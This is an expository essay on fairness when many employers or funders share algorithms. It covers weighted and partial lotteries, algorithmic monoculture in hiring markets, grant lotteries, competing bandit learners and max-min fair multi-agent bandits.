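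Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, and a single example would be enough for a model to learn that such people do well. A sample of 1,000 records contains no such person 37% of the time. If ten employers train on the same sample and it has this gap, none of them has evidence about these applicants, and all ten may reject them. To cut the chance of a gap to 1%, the sample would have to be about 4.6 times as large. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance of total rejection, no matter how the models are trained on that one sample.

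If the ten employers each collected their own 1,000 records, the chance that all ten samples lacked such a person would be about 1 in 22,000. The chance would be the same if they pooled the samples into one set of 10,000, and each employer would have ten times as much data to learn from. Pooling therefore protects applicants from gaps in the data just as well as keeping the records separate does. Neither approach helps an applicant who does badly at a vendor's games for reasons unrelated to the job, because every additional record would contain the same mistake.

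## Lotteries as a remedy, and the objection that places are fixed

Employers can make their decisions differ by using lotteries, as well as by varying the software or the training data. Jain and colleagues suggest that employers should sometimes hold them, so that a person turned down by one employer still has a real chance at the next. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which holds that we can owe people a chance even if nobody would learn anything by choosing them. Hedden and Raghavan, who think critics exaggerate the dangers of shared algorithms, object that changing how employers choose does not create jobs.

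### Claims

In Broome's theory, a person has a claim to a good when others owe it to her as a matter of fairness. Claims can come from need, merit or what a person deserves. Some claims exist only when there is something to hand out. For example, the best candidate for a job has no claim on a company with no openings.

A doctor who compares only benefits gives a kidney to whoever would gain most, and then has nothing left to consider. A claim to the kidney still counts after someone else gets it, though unlike a right, it doesn't settle by itself what the doctor must do. If two patients have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way, simply giving the kidney to one of them ignores the other's equal claim. The doctor can't divide the kidney, but she can give both patients the same chance of getting it, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction".

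When claims are unequal, Broome wants each person's chance to be proportional to the strength of their claim. Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions: a person with a stronger claim must have a higher chance, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. An employer that always takes the top candidates gives everyone else no chance, and treats someone who just missed the same as someone far behind. A lottery with equal chances ignores how strong the claims are.

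Suppose one kidney could go to a patient with a 0.51 chance of surviving the operation or to another with a 0.49 chance, and that these figures measure their claims. Broome finds it implausible that fairness should require equal chances for equal claims but no chance for a slightly weaker one. His lottery would give the patients chances of 51% and 49%. But if the figures were 0.99 and 0.01, the second patient would get the kidney one time in a hundred, and Jain and colleagues accept that this could be very unfair to the first.

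They credit the objection to the philosopher Brad Hooker, whose examples are different. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, imagines a single dose of medicine that could save one person's life or another person's little finger. Even if a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a weighted lottery would sometimes save the finger and let the other person die. Hooker sees no unfairness in giving the medicine to the person with the far stronger claim. He thinks lotteries are fair only between people with equal claims, because equal chances are the best substitute for equal shares of something we can't divide.

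In the two kidney cases, the lottery reduces the average chance of survival by the same amount, just under one percentage point. When the patients' chances are 0.51 and 0.49, the weaker patient wins about half the time, but each win lowers the chance of survival by only 0.02. When they are 0.99 and 0.01, the weaker patient rarely wins, but each win lowers it by 0.98. Average benefit therefore can't explain why one lottery seems reasonable and the other doesn't.

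Piller gives a better explanation in *Treating Broome Fairly*, and thinks that most critics have misread Broome. On Piller's reading, holding a lottery can be unfair because the person with the weaker claim may win, and skipping it can be unfair because that person then has no chance. Suppose two workers share a job and only one can go home early. If one did 51% of the work, denying the other a 49% chance is the greater unfairness. If one did 90%, risking that the other goes home early is the greater unfairness. Piller notes that Broome recommended lotteries only where claims are "equal or roughly equal".

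This answers Hooker's examples and still allows a lottery in near-ties, where Hooker's rule would let a difference of 0.02 decide who gets the kidney. The decision-maker must also judge how close the claims have to be for a lottery. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that it is almost impossible to work out the strength of claims accurately, although Sharadin argues that this does not undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. Jain and colleagues reply that measurement is a problem for every way of ranking people, including by expected benefit.

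### A draw near the cut-off

In Jain and colleagues' full weighted lottery, the employer fills places one at a time. For each place, every remaining applicant's chance is their claim divided by the total of all remaining claims. Their partial lottery accepts people with very strong claims outright, rejects those with very weak claims, and draws among the rest. With 1,000 applicants for 250 places, one version gives 125 places to the people with the strongest claims and holds a weighted lottery among the next 250 for the other 125.

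The two versions have very different effects. Suppose each person's claim equals their chance of doing well if chosen, and claims are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that ten employers know these claims exactly, consider the same people and hold separate lotteries.

| How each employer picks a quarter | Average claim of those picked | Turned down by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest claims | 0.88 | 75% |
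| Partial lottery | 0.85 | 63% |
| Full weighted lottery | 0.65 | 16% |
| Equal chances | 0.50 | 6% |

The full lottery often turns away strong applicants, since even the strongest has only a 45% chance at each employer. The partial lottery largely avoids this, but it gives no chance to the 625 applicants with the weakest claims. It mainly helps people just below the cut-off, as the near-tie argument supports, and does nothing for someone whose score is wrong by a wide margin.

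In Jain and colleagues' simulations, each decision-maker saw the claims with small random errors. The simulations covered five distributions of claims, from mostly weak to mostly strong. When claims were bunched around the average, one person in four was selected, and there were more than two decision-makers, partial lotteries that lowered expected utility by 2% reduced the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20%. Expected utility is the expected share of the chosen people who do well.

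They also used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no help finding work, 44% of whom stayed unemployed for at least a year. The models had to pick the quarter most likely to stay unemployed that long. On average, 63.3% of the people they picked did, and a partial lottery lowered that figure by about 0.8 percentage points. The loss is small partly because the models are not very accurate. More than a third of the people they picked found work within a year, so their ranking of people near the cut-off can't be very reliable.

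A more precise method draws lots only where the predictions are unstable. Jain and colleagues retrained a model 11 times on random halves of the data and accepted anyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter. They filled the remaining places by lottery, giving more weight to people whom more versions had picked. With one type of model, this method filled 32% of the places by lottery and lost 0.2 points, while a lottery of the same size near the cut-off lost 0.6 points.

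They did less for people who are unlike anyone in the data. Their lottery for such people divided about 2% of the places among 20% of the population, which gives each person about a 2.5% chance of a place. The evidence for all these methods comes from simulations and old records, and no employment office has tried them on real people.

### A lottery with nothing left to learn

Jain and colleagues base their lottery on people's claims and don't intend it as a way to learn. It would continue even after the decision-maker knew everything, because a person with a slightly weaker claim still has a claim. The random choices in Thompson sampling and FairBandits, by contrast, fade or stop as evidence builds up.

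If claims equal merit, a weighted lottery for a single place gives the same chances as proportional shares, the rule under which Ann got 67% of the jobs and Ben 33%. But claims may instead depend on need. An employment office might get better results by helping people who are easy to place in jobs, although those who would otherwise stay unemployed for a year have stronger claims.

The weighted lottery also satisfies δ-fairness when the employer knows everyone's merit, since it never gives a weaker applicant a higher chance. It may fail to when the employer has only estimates of merit, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that people whose estimates have larger errors could get lower chances than others with weaker claims. During its learning phase, FairBandits avoids this by giving everyone in the chain the same chance, which violates Broome's requirement that stronger claims count for more.

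### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan first argue that even with a shared algorithm, a person one firm rejects can get a job at another. They consider firms that hire one after another, each taking the best remaining person on a shared ranking, so the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next.

Suppose candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each. Whatever the firms do, one candidate will not get a job. If the firms share a ranking, C is jobless in the two of the six possible rankings that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C is jobless in 12. To someone who knows nothing about the algorithms, C's risk is one in three either way.

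Critics might still fear that a shared algorithm would shut out an entire group. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, a shared algorithm leaves a group of ten jobless by ranking its members as the bottom ten. Ninety different algorithms seem much less likely to all do this, but the group could be shut out even if they don't, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm prefers someone different. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that the risk depends on which algorithms are available. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If none does, sharing one guarantees that no group is, while separate algorithms could still shut one out by accident.

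The number of people without jobs also stays fixed in a larger model, but who they are depends on whether firms share an algorithm. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, assume that every applicant has a true value that is the same to all firms, but firms see only estimates with random errors. A shared algorithm gives all firms the same estimate, while separate algorithms make separate errors. Each firm makes offers to everyone above a bar, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The bar settles where firms exactly fill their jobs. The result is a stable matching, in which no applicant and firm would both prefer each other to what they have.

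An applicant who faces 25 separate algorithms has 25 chances of being overrated, so firms must set a higher cutoff to avoid hiring too many people. One of Peng and Garg's simulations assumes that there are half as many jobs as applicants, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors are spread evenly up to 0.5 in either direction. Under these assumptions, the cutoff is 0.50 with a shared algorithm and about 0.96 with 25 separate ones. Their formulas give the following chances of getting a job.

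| Applicant's true value | Shared algorithm | 25 separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Average of all applicants | 50% | 50% |

Hedden and Raghavan are therefore right about the number, but sharing an algorithm leaves one in five of the strong applicants in the fourth row jobless, each because of a single bad estimate. Separate algorithms almost never do this if very large errors are rare enough. Weak applicants, however, are better off with a shared algorithm.

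Applicants also benefit from a shared algorithm. Everyone who gets a job gets the one they like best, because a score high enough for one firm is high enough for all. Applicants also don't need to apply widely, whereas with separate algorithms each additional application is another chance. Peng and Garg mention that American college applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

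In the same model, suppose the number of jobs is fixed and all 25 firms fill them by lottery, with chances proportional to claims. If the firms draw separately, each applicant has 25 tries, but each try is correspondingly harder to win because there are no more jobs than in one shared draw. With proportional weights the two effects cancel exactly, so every applicant has the same chance of getting some job either way. One national lottery would therefore honour claims to a job as well as 25 separate ones, and it would also give every winner their first choice.

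### Unequal claims and unequal chances

Broome's argument concerns people's chances, so counting how many people go without jobs does not answer it. Hedden and Raghavan also consider a version based on chances. A shared algorithm seems to give each candidate a chance of either 0 or 1, while separate algorithms give most people a chance in between.

They reply that a shared algorithm may include some randomness, while separate algorithms may include none. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C while firm 2 ranks them A, C, B. B is left without a job if firm 1 hires first, and C is if firm 2 does. Once the order is settled, each candidate's chance of a job is either zero or one. This is a good reply to anyone who wants different algorithms for the sake of people's chances, but it isn't an objection to an actual lottery.

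Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that unequal claims call for lottery chances at all. When job candidates differ in merit, perhaps fairness just requires giving the jobs to the best ones. They note that Broome says he finds this implausible but gives no argument. Their doubt is strongest when the differences in merit are large and well measured, but it has the same difficulty as Hooker's rule when they are small or uncertain.

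Even if Broome is right, they add, having some chance is not always better than having none. Suppose two candidates ought to have chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving the stronger candidate the job outright makes the chances 1 and 0, which is closer to the ideal than the 0.5 each would get from a coin toss. An employer that holds a badly weighted lottery may therefore treat people less fairly than one that holds none. A lottery with the right weights would match the ideal exactly, so the argument counts only against badly weighted lotteries.

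### When one success leads to the next

Some unfairness appears only over time, as when getting one opportunity makes a person more likely to get later ones, so that small early differences grow into lasting ones. Jain and colleagues call this patterned inequality, a term they take from Benjamin Eidelson. Dana's first loan, for example, gave her a record that made later lenders want to lend to her. In medicine, a patient's predicted survival partly reflects their past care and insurance. If a hospital uses that prediction to choose whom to treat, people who had poor care in the past get less care now.

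Suppose two applicants have claims of 0.51 and 0.49, and each success adds 0.1 to the winner's claim. An employer that always picks the stronger claim will give five successive openings to the first applicant, leaving the second 0.52 behind. If the employer instead fills each opening by a lottery weighted by their claims, the second applicant has about a 7% chance of getting none of the five.

A lottery does not remove the snowball effect, however. If the second applicant wins the first draw, her chance in the next is 54%, and if she loses, it is 45%. With a lottery, who benefits from an early success depends partly on luck. Jain and colleagues accept that randomising helps only under certain conditions, such as when the benefit of an early success is large enough and many people start with similar claims.

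Hedden and Raghavan observe that when claims are based on need, a person who has just received help usually needs less of it, so their claim weakens and the same people would not keep winning even without a lottery. Repeated wins by the same people are a danger mainly where claims are based on merit or predicted results.

They also doubt that separate algorithms spread jobs more evenly over the years. Suppose firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so that A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C are hired again and B is jobless again. If the firms had shared either ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out. A fresh lottery each year would also give B a chance, whether or not the firms shared it.

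### Interviews, awards and empty posts

The argument from fixed jobs holds only if the number of places is fixed and each person takes at most one. Full-time jobs meet both conditions. A worker's full-time labour is rival between firms, in the economists' sense that one firm's having it stops others from having it.

Interviews are different, because a firm that interviews someone does not stop other firms from doing so. That is why linking the ten employers' draws could change how many people got no interview without changing the number of interviews. Screening may not have a fixed number of places, since a vendor such as pymetrics recommends everyone above a set score. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed pass mark, sharing an algorithm makes people more likely to fail everywhere. They say that applying this to jobs would mean assuming that separate algorithms create more jobs, but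 the screening stage does not require that assumption.

They respond that an interview is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. They allow that it may bring confidence and practice, but they see little gain in considering more people if the same ones get hired. But interviews partly determine who gets hired. An applicant can't impress anyone in person if every firm's software filters them out, so spreading interviews more widely can change who gets the jobs even if it can't change how many there are.

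One person can also collect loans, scholarships and research grants from several sources. If ten scholarship funds with 100 awards each rank the same students the same way, 100 students may get every award, whereas separate lotteries near the cut-off would spread the money among more people. Rules against holding two awards at once would make scholarships more like jobs.

Even the number of people hired can change if firms compete for the same candidates and leave posts empty. Peng and Garg assume that the market always fills the posts. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026, first released in 2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, instead model a single round in which firms choose at the same time whom to interview. All firms see the same score for each applicant, the probability of passing an interview, and an applicant with several offers accepts one at random.

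Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, each with a score equal to their chance of passing an interview, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two firms can interview 200 people each, and anyone who passes at one firm would pass at the other. If both interview the top 200, about 180 people get jobs. If they divide the top 400 between them, about 320 do, with the same number of interviews. Baek and colleagues show that when firms can interview only a few people each, dividing the applicants among the firms can multiply the number of hires by almost the number of firms.

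Firms that anticipate each other's choices would end up close to the best division without a central planner. But each firm would need to know how many others are interviewing each person, and Baek and colleagues calculate that learning this from its own results would take hundreds of interviews. Baek and colleagues suggest that hiring platforms tell firms how much competition there is for each candidate.

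A lottery would help firms that don't have this information. If each of the two firms drew its 200 interviewees at random from the top 400, three in four of those people would get at least one interview and about 240 would get jobs. That recovers less than half of what the firms lose by pursuing the same people. Hedden and Raghavan mention this kind of congestion as a small caveat. Its size depends on how easily a firm with an empty post can try again, which can't be studied in a one-round model.

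### Lotteries that funders already run

Some schools have long used lotteries to fill places, and hospitals have used them to allocate COVID-19 treatments. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes their spread among research funders. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using them in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2019. The paper also lists the Volkswagen Foundation, the British Academy, the Science Foundation of Ireland and the European Research Council.

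Most of the funders on their list set a minimum standard and then draw lots, with equal chances, among all the proposals that meet it. Goldberg and colleagues object that this can fund a clearly weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. Suppose the standard is 60 points and, allowing for reviewers' errors, one proposal deserves between 85 and 95 and another between 62 and 70. Both have the same chance in the draw, so the weaker one may win and the stronger one lose. Few would call these proposals tied, and Hooker and Broome would also object that the lottery ignores the difference in strength.

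The Swiss foundation draws lots only near the cut-off. It estimates every proposal's quality, along with a range for the likely error. If it has money for 50 grants, it places a provisional line at the estimate of the 50th-best proposal. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it. Proposals whose ranges include the line enter a lottery for the remaining grants. This resembles Jain and colleagues' partial lottery, except that the number of proposals in the lottery depends on how uncertain the reviewers' scores are, and each has an equal chance.

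Goldberg and colleagues found that, under this method, an arbitrarily small change to one proposal's range can sometimes turn a lottery among all the proposals into a choice with no randomness. Their method, MERIT, sets each proposal's chance of funding so that the funder's worst result, across all the rankings the ranges allow, is as good as possible. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose range lies entirely above its own. On simulated reviews modelled on real grant and conference data, MERIT picked about as many good proposals on average as the other methods, and more in the worst case.

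Oddly, under this lottery, as under the other two, adding a grant can lower a proposal's chance of being funded. Suppose proposal 1 is certainly better than proposals 3 and 4, but proposal 2 can't be ranked against any of the others. If there is one grant, proposals 1 and 2 each have an even chance. If there are two, proposal 1 is sure to be in the top two and gets one. The other three compete for the remaining grant, and proposal 2's chance falls to one in three. Goldberg and colleagues proved that no method can do as well as possible in the worst case and also guarantee that extra money never lowers any proposal's chance.

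They also proved that a funder who can put a probability on every possible outcome, and who cares only about expected results, never needs a lottery, because some fixed choice is always at least as good. Such a funder would need another reason to hold a lottery, and Broome's theory offers one if applicants have claims on the money. The funder would then have to decide what gives an applicant a claim, and whether a scientist who already holds three grants has as strong a claim as one who holds none.

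## What happens when many learners explore at once

Scientists often apply to several funders, and each funder learns from how its own grants turn out. The theory of one learner leaves out the effects of the others. The other funders have results that a single funder could use, compete with it for the same scientists, and change the options it faces as they learn.

### Separate records and shared mistakes

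Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of exploration is perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. They modelled it with greedy learners who arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each of which ends in success or failure. In one version, everyone sees all the earlier results. In the other, learners belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few starting results that everybody has. They asked how often the combined record of all the groups would fail to show which option is better. In simulations of 1,000 choices, it failed less often the more groups there were. They also proved that, over a long enough run, the combined record of separate groups fails less often than the record of a single group.

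In the example of groups A and B, where A is better, a greedy employer has at least a 21% chance of getting stuck on B. Suppose the chance is 25% and there are four such employers. If they share one record, all four get stuck one time in four, but if each keeps its own record from the start, this happens only one time in 256. In every other case at least one employer keeps interviewing people from A, and the combined record would eventually show that they do better.

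The employers gain nothing from this on average, because one in four of them is stuck under either arrangement. The theorem is about what an outsider with every record could work out, and the model has no such outsider. Applicants from group A do gain, because the risk that every employer stops interviewing them is far smaller.

Separate records also help only if the starting results do not already settle the choice between A and B. If every group starts with the same unlucky results, one failure from A and one success from B, no group ever tries A again.

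A shared record has an advantage when a few people ignore it. Suppose the four employers share a record that is stuck on B because A's only result is a failure, and one recruiter in twenty chooses between the groups by tossing a coin. One interview in forty then goes to A. On average, A's success rate rises above B's after about five of these interviews, or about 200 interviews in all, and everyone who follows the record then switches to A. From then on, the employers lose about five hires per 1,000 interviews because of the coin-tossers, compared with 200 if nobody had tossed a coin.

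Nobody in this example intends to explore, but the randomness leads them to do so. Variety in people's circumstances can have the same effect, which can also make greedy choice work. Hedden and Raghavan add that a few people who like taking risks can explore for everyone else. But the others benefit only if they see the results, so an employer with a separate record would not learn of a recruiter's lucky discovery.

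### Firms that hire from one pool

In that model, any number of learners can choose the same option at once, whereas only one firm can employ a person full-time. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a second simulation, in which several firms hire from the same 100 candidates for 200 rounds. In each round the firms take turns, and each hires the remaining candidate with the best estimated success rate. Firms that choose late have to try people lower in the ranking, so some exploration happens even if all the firms use the same one. At the end of each round, every firm sees how every hire turned out.

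The versions of the simulation differ only in what the firms know at the start. With shared information, all the firms have the same five results for each candidate. With separate information, each firm has its own five. With pooled information, every firm has all the firms' results. Over 1,000 runs, separate information led to lower total regret than shared information for every number of firms that Hedden and Raghavan tried, whether the order of hiring was fixed or random. Pooling led to much lower regret than either.

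Much of the advantage of separate information may come from there being more of it. With 20 firms, the separate version starts with 100 results per candidate and the shared version with five. Hedden and Raghavan also assume that the firms' starting errors are unrelated. They consider this implausible but chose it to give separate firms their best case. They acknowledge that real firms would not normally publish how their employees perform. Pooling may not be practical either, because it could mean asking every hiring manager for an opinion of every candidate.

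A shared algorithm could instead explore deliberately, for example by using UCB. Hedden and Raghavan worry that its users would not accept this, because a recruiter who needs a good candidate today has no reason to take a doubtful one for the benefit of later recruiters. They add that large online platforms run experiments on their users without losing all of them.

### A more accurate algorithm and worse hires

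Firms can also end up sharing an algorithm that makes all of them worse off. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm uses either its own recruiter or an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter. The recruiters make separate mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

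Suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Both follow the Mallows model, a standard assumption that a ranking's likelihood falls by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
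|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 0.638 | 0.618 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival chooses. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 0.618 each, slightly less than the 0.621 they would have got if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If it uses the shared algorithm, it has to take the runner-up because the first choice has already been hired, and the runner-up is worth 0.500 on average. If both firms used recruiters, the second firm's recruiter would compare the two remaining people afresh and choose someone worth 0.527 on average.

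Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model this can happen no matter how accurate the recruiters are or what the candidates are worth, provided the algorithm is better than the recruiters by the right small amount. For other models, they give two conditions that together guarantee it. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each must be better on average than the second choice. Second, a firm must do better when the firm that hires before it judges less accurately.

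Some plausible models of error do not meet these conditions. In the Plackett–Luce model, it makes no difference whether firms share a ranking or use separate, equally accurate ones. In another model, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

The losses also tend to be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less than if both had used recruiters. In another, with three firms, each firm got about 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. According to Hedden and Raghavan, its result means that firms that choose their own methods will always get at least half of the best possible total, and usually much more. Firms that could gain from a separate source of information also have a reason to look for one.

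### Customers who avoid experiments

An employer with 200 applicants per opening can explore without losing its applicants, but a clinic or an online service that experiments may lose the people it learns from. Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020), in *Competing Bandits*, studied two firms with the same bandit problem. Customers arrive one at a time and choose a firm, which picks an option for them and sees the result. Each firm learns only from its own customers. Each commits to a learning method before the first customer arrives and aims to attract as many customers as it can.

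Suppose two clinics treat the same illness. A standard drug cures 60% of patients, and a new drug is equally likely to cure 80% or 20%. A single clinic with 1,000 patients could try the new drug on ten of them and give it to the rest if at least six recovered. On average, this would cure over 90 more people than using the standard drug throughout.

Suppose there are two clinics, and patients know how each one makes decisions and always choose the one that gives them the better chance of successful treatment. One clinic uses the standard drug, which gives the first patient a 60% chance, and the other tries the new drug, which gives a 50% chance. The patient chooses the standard drug, so the experimenting clinic learns nothing and the next patient faces the same choice. Every patient does the same, and nobody finds out whether the new drug is better.

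Aridor and colleagues proved that when customers behave this way and choose at random between equally good firms, greedy choice is the best method whatever the rival does, and the only equilibrium is for both firms to use it. A firm that departs from greedy choice offers its next customer a slightly worse expected result and loses all further customers. This holds whatever the reason for the departure, so a clinic that drew lots among drugs to treat its early patients fairly would also lose its patients.

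The result depends on how consistently patients choose the clinic that looks better. If one patient in ten picks a clinic by tossing a coin, the experimenting clinic gets one patient in twenty even when everyone else avoids it. After about 200 patients have chosen between the clinics, it has tried the new drug on about ten. It can then offer a new patient about a 70% chance of a cure, and everyone who compares the clinics will switch to it. Aridor and colleagues proved that a firm with a sufficiently better learning method wins in this way after an initial phase.

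A firm can usually beat an exploring rival by copying its method but, in some rounds, choosing the option that currently looks best. The firm then learns more slowly but offers customers a better result today, so the exploring rival may lose. If customers are more likely, rather than certain, to choose the better firm, and that likelihood grows with the difference between the firms, a better learner wins more reliably but by a smaller margin.

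Aridor and colleagues also ran simulations with ten options and 2,000 customers, who chose the firm that had done better for its last 100 customers. The outcome depended on the options and on how much the firms knew at the start.

- When most options were either very good or very bad and each firm started with 20 results, Thompson sampling attracted 31% of customers against a greedy rival. In at least half of the runs, one firm got every customer.
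- When each firm started with 500 results instead, Thompson sampling attracted 75%.
- When one option was somewhat better than nine equal ones, Thompson sampling attracted 68% even with only 20 starting results.

A head start also makes exploration worthwhile, because a firm with no rival can experiment without losing customers to one. In one set of simulations, a firm that had the market to itself for the first 200 customers later kept at least 88% of customers if it used Thompson sampling, but could keep as little as 70% if it used greedy choice. Customers got better results when one firm had a head start than when both firms started together. Aridor and colleagues conclude that firms adopt the better learning methods at intermediate levels of competition, since exploring loses customers when competition is fierce, and a firm without competitors may have no reason to explore.

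Customers in these models see only the next result, and firms compete only on quality. Real patients may choose a hospital because it runs trials, and a clinic could compensate people for taking part. Either would make exploration easier than it is in the theorem.

### When rivals hire the discovery

An employer that explores may lose the benefit to its rivals. Suppose a firm can fill a post with a proven worker, who earns it $10,000 a year after pay, or try an unproven one. One unproven worker in four would earn the firm $30,000 a year, and the others nothing. A trial year earns $7,500 on average, so exploring costs the firm $2,500. If the trial finds a $30,000 worker, the firm gains an extra $20,000 for each later year it keeps her on the same pay. Averaged over all trials, that gain is $5,000 per later year. Exploring is therefore profitable if the firm keeps the benefit for more than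 half a year.

If rivals can see that an unproven worker has done well, they will offer her more. Once her pay has risen by $20,000, she is worth no more to the firm than a proven worker. If this happens straight away, the firm loses $2,500 on an average trial and never recovers it, so it will not try unproven workers at all. Yet over ten years an average trial would have produced $42,500 of extra value, shared between the workers and their employers.

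Exploring pays when

p × g × m > c

where p is the chance that the unproven worker is excellent, g is the yearly gain from an excellent worker, m is the number of years of that gain that the firm keeps, and c is the cost of the trial. Rivals affect only m. It is larger if performance records are private, if changing jobs is difficult or if contracts are long. All of these help the firm to keep the benefit by making it harder for the worker to be paid what she is worth. The firm could also pay $2,500 less in the trial year, which would shift the cost of exploring to the unproven workers, three in four of whom would get nothing in return.

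A firm may learn something about a whole group of people instead of one person. If it discovers that graduates of some college do well, its rivals can copy it by watching whom it hires. This does the firm little harm if there are plenty of such graduates, because any number of firms can use the same information. If there are few, the rivals will bid up their pay. Employers may therefore have more reason to explore a large group that others have ignored than a small one.

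Economists have long studied learners who can watch one another, and Aridor and colleagues note that in these models each learner prefers to leave the exploring to others. This temptation would be strongest in conditions like those of Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulation, where every firm sees every result after each round. But the simulation doesn't measure the resulting harm, because its firms are greedy and never give up immediate gains to explore. The résumé-screening study doesn't measure it either, because only one company explores in it.

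### Options that change because others are learning

UCB and FairBandits rely on each option's average reward staying the same. If another learner can choose the same option, the average depends on what that learner does. Suppose two employers fill slots at the same time, and one applicant from group A and one from group B apply to both. If only one employer interviews the A applicant, it hires them 70% of the time. If both do, each hires them 35% of the time. For the B applicant, the figures are 50% and 25%.

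The better group for each employer now depends on which group the other interviews. If the rival interviews A, B is better, with a success rate of 50% against 35% for A. If the rival interviews B, A is better, with 70% against 25% for B. An employer whose rival was also interviewing A half the time would record an average success rate of about 52% for A, which is wrong whether or not the rival is there. A guarantee that the employer will find the option with the highest fixed average does not help here, because neither group has a fixed average.

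Two employers that use UCB on one shared record would do especially badly, because they would always choose the same group. Together they would make at most 0.7 hires per slot, compared with 1.2 if they chose different groups. They would do better with separate records or with Thompson sampling, either of which would sometimes send them to different groups.

Groups of AI agents have the same problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents saw the same record and each decided where to send a request. Giving each agent a different private number raised the group's average number of completed jobs, out of eight, from 6.00 to 7.25 with the model Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini. Giving all nine the same number did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the differences between the agents. A third model, Haiku,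 sent every request to the same place whether or not it had a number.

Another way to avoid clashes is for one decision-maker to serve everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent acting for all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, the users were researchers sharing a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result with one model and 32% with another, while the teams achieved 30% and 12%, even though their members could message each other. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the teams' results at every team size.

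The study does not test any bandit method, because its agents don't learn over many rounds. It also doesn't show that one decision-maker is always needed. In a simulated clinic, the teams followed shared instructions about booking urgent patients and did better than the single agent (95% against 84% with one model, and 92% against 74% with the other).

### Fair shares for the learners

Some bandit methods let many learners divide the options fairly without a central decision-maker. Bistritz, Baharav and colleagues (2020), in *My Fair Bandit*, studied learners that can't send each other messages, such as wireless devices sharing radio channels. Each channel has a different average value for each device, and the devices don't know these values at first. If two devices use the same channel at once, both transmissions fail.

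The goal is max-min fairness, which means making the worst-off device's expected reward as high as possible. In one simulation, four channels have the following values to four devices.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Device 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Device 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Device 4 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

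The total is highest, at 2.15, when device 4 takes channel 2 and device 2 takes channel 3, which is worth only 0.25 to device 2. Under max-min fairness, each device takes the channel with its own number and gets 0.50. This lowers the total to 2.00 but doubles what the worst-off device gets.

To find this division, the devices go through the same four phases again and again.

1. Every device tries channels at random to estimate what each one is worth to it.
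2. All the devices use the same target, such as 0.4. Each picks at random among the channels that seem to be worth at least that much to it. A device that clashes with another picks again, and a device that doesn't clash stays where it is.
3. Any device that is still clashing goes through all the channels in turn, which makes every other device clash once. If no device notices a clash, they all know that the division worked and raise the target by the same amount.
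4. The devices use the best division they have found recently, for a period that gets a third longer each time.

The devices occasionally reset the target to zero, in case early errors misled them. Regret here is the gap between what the worst-off device gets and what it would get under the best division. Over T turns, regret grows only slightly faster than log T, and no method can make it grow more slowly than log T.

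Devices that can't exchange messages find it harder to reach max-min fairness than the highest total. Usually only one division gives the highest total, but several may be equally good for the worst-off device, and the devices have to settle on the same one. In *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (2023), devices first learn what the channels are worth and then work out a fair division through a kind of auction among themselves.

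The devices need no messages, but they all have to run the same program and start each phase together. They also have to cooperate. Device 4 gets 0.40 less per turn than it would in the division with the highest total. If it stayed on channel 2, device 2 would get nothing there and would eventually do better by leaving. Bistritz and colleagues assume that no device behaves like this, which is reasonable for equipment built to a common standard but not for rival employers. Learning is also slow. In all 100 runs with four devices, the devices found the fair division by the end of the third cycle, about 31,000 turns with the study's settings.

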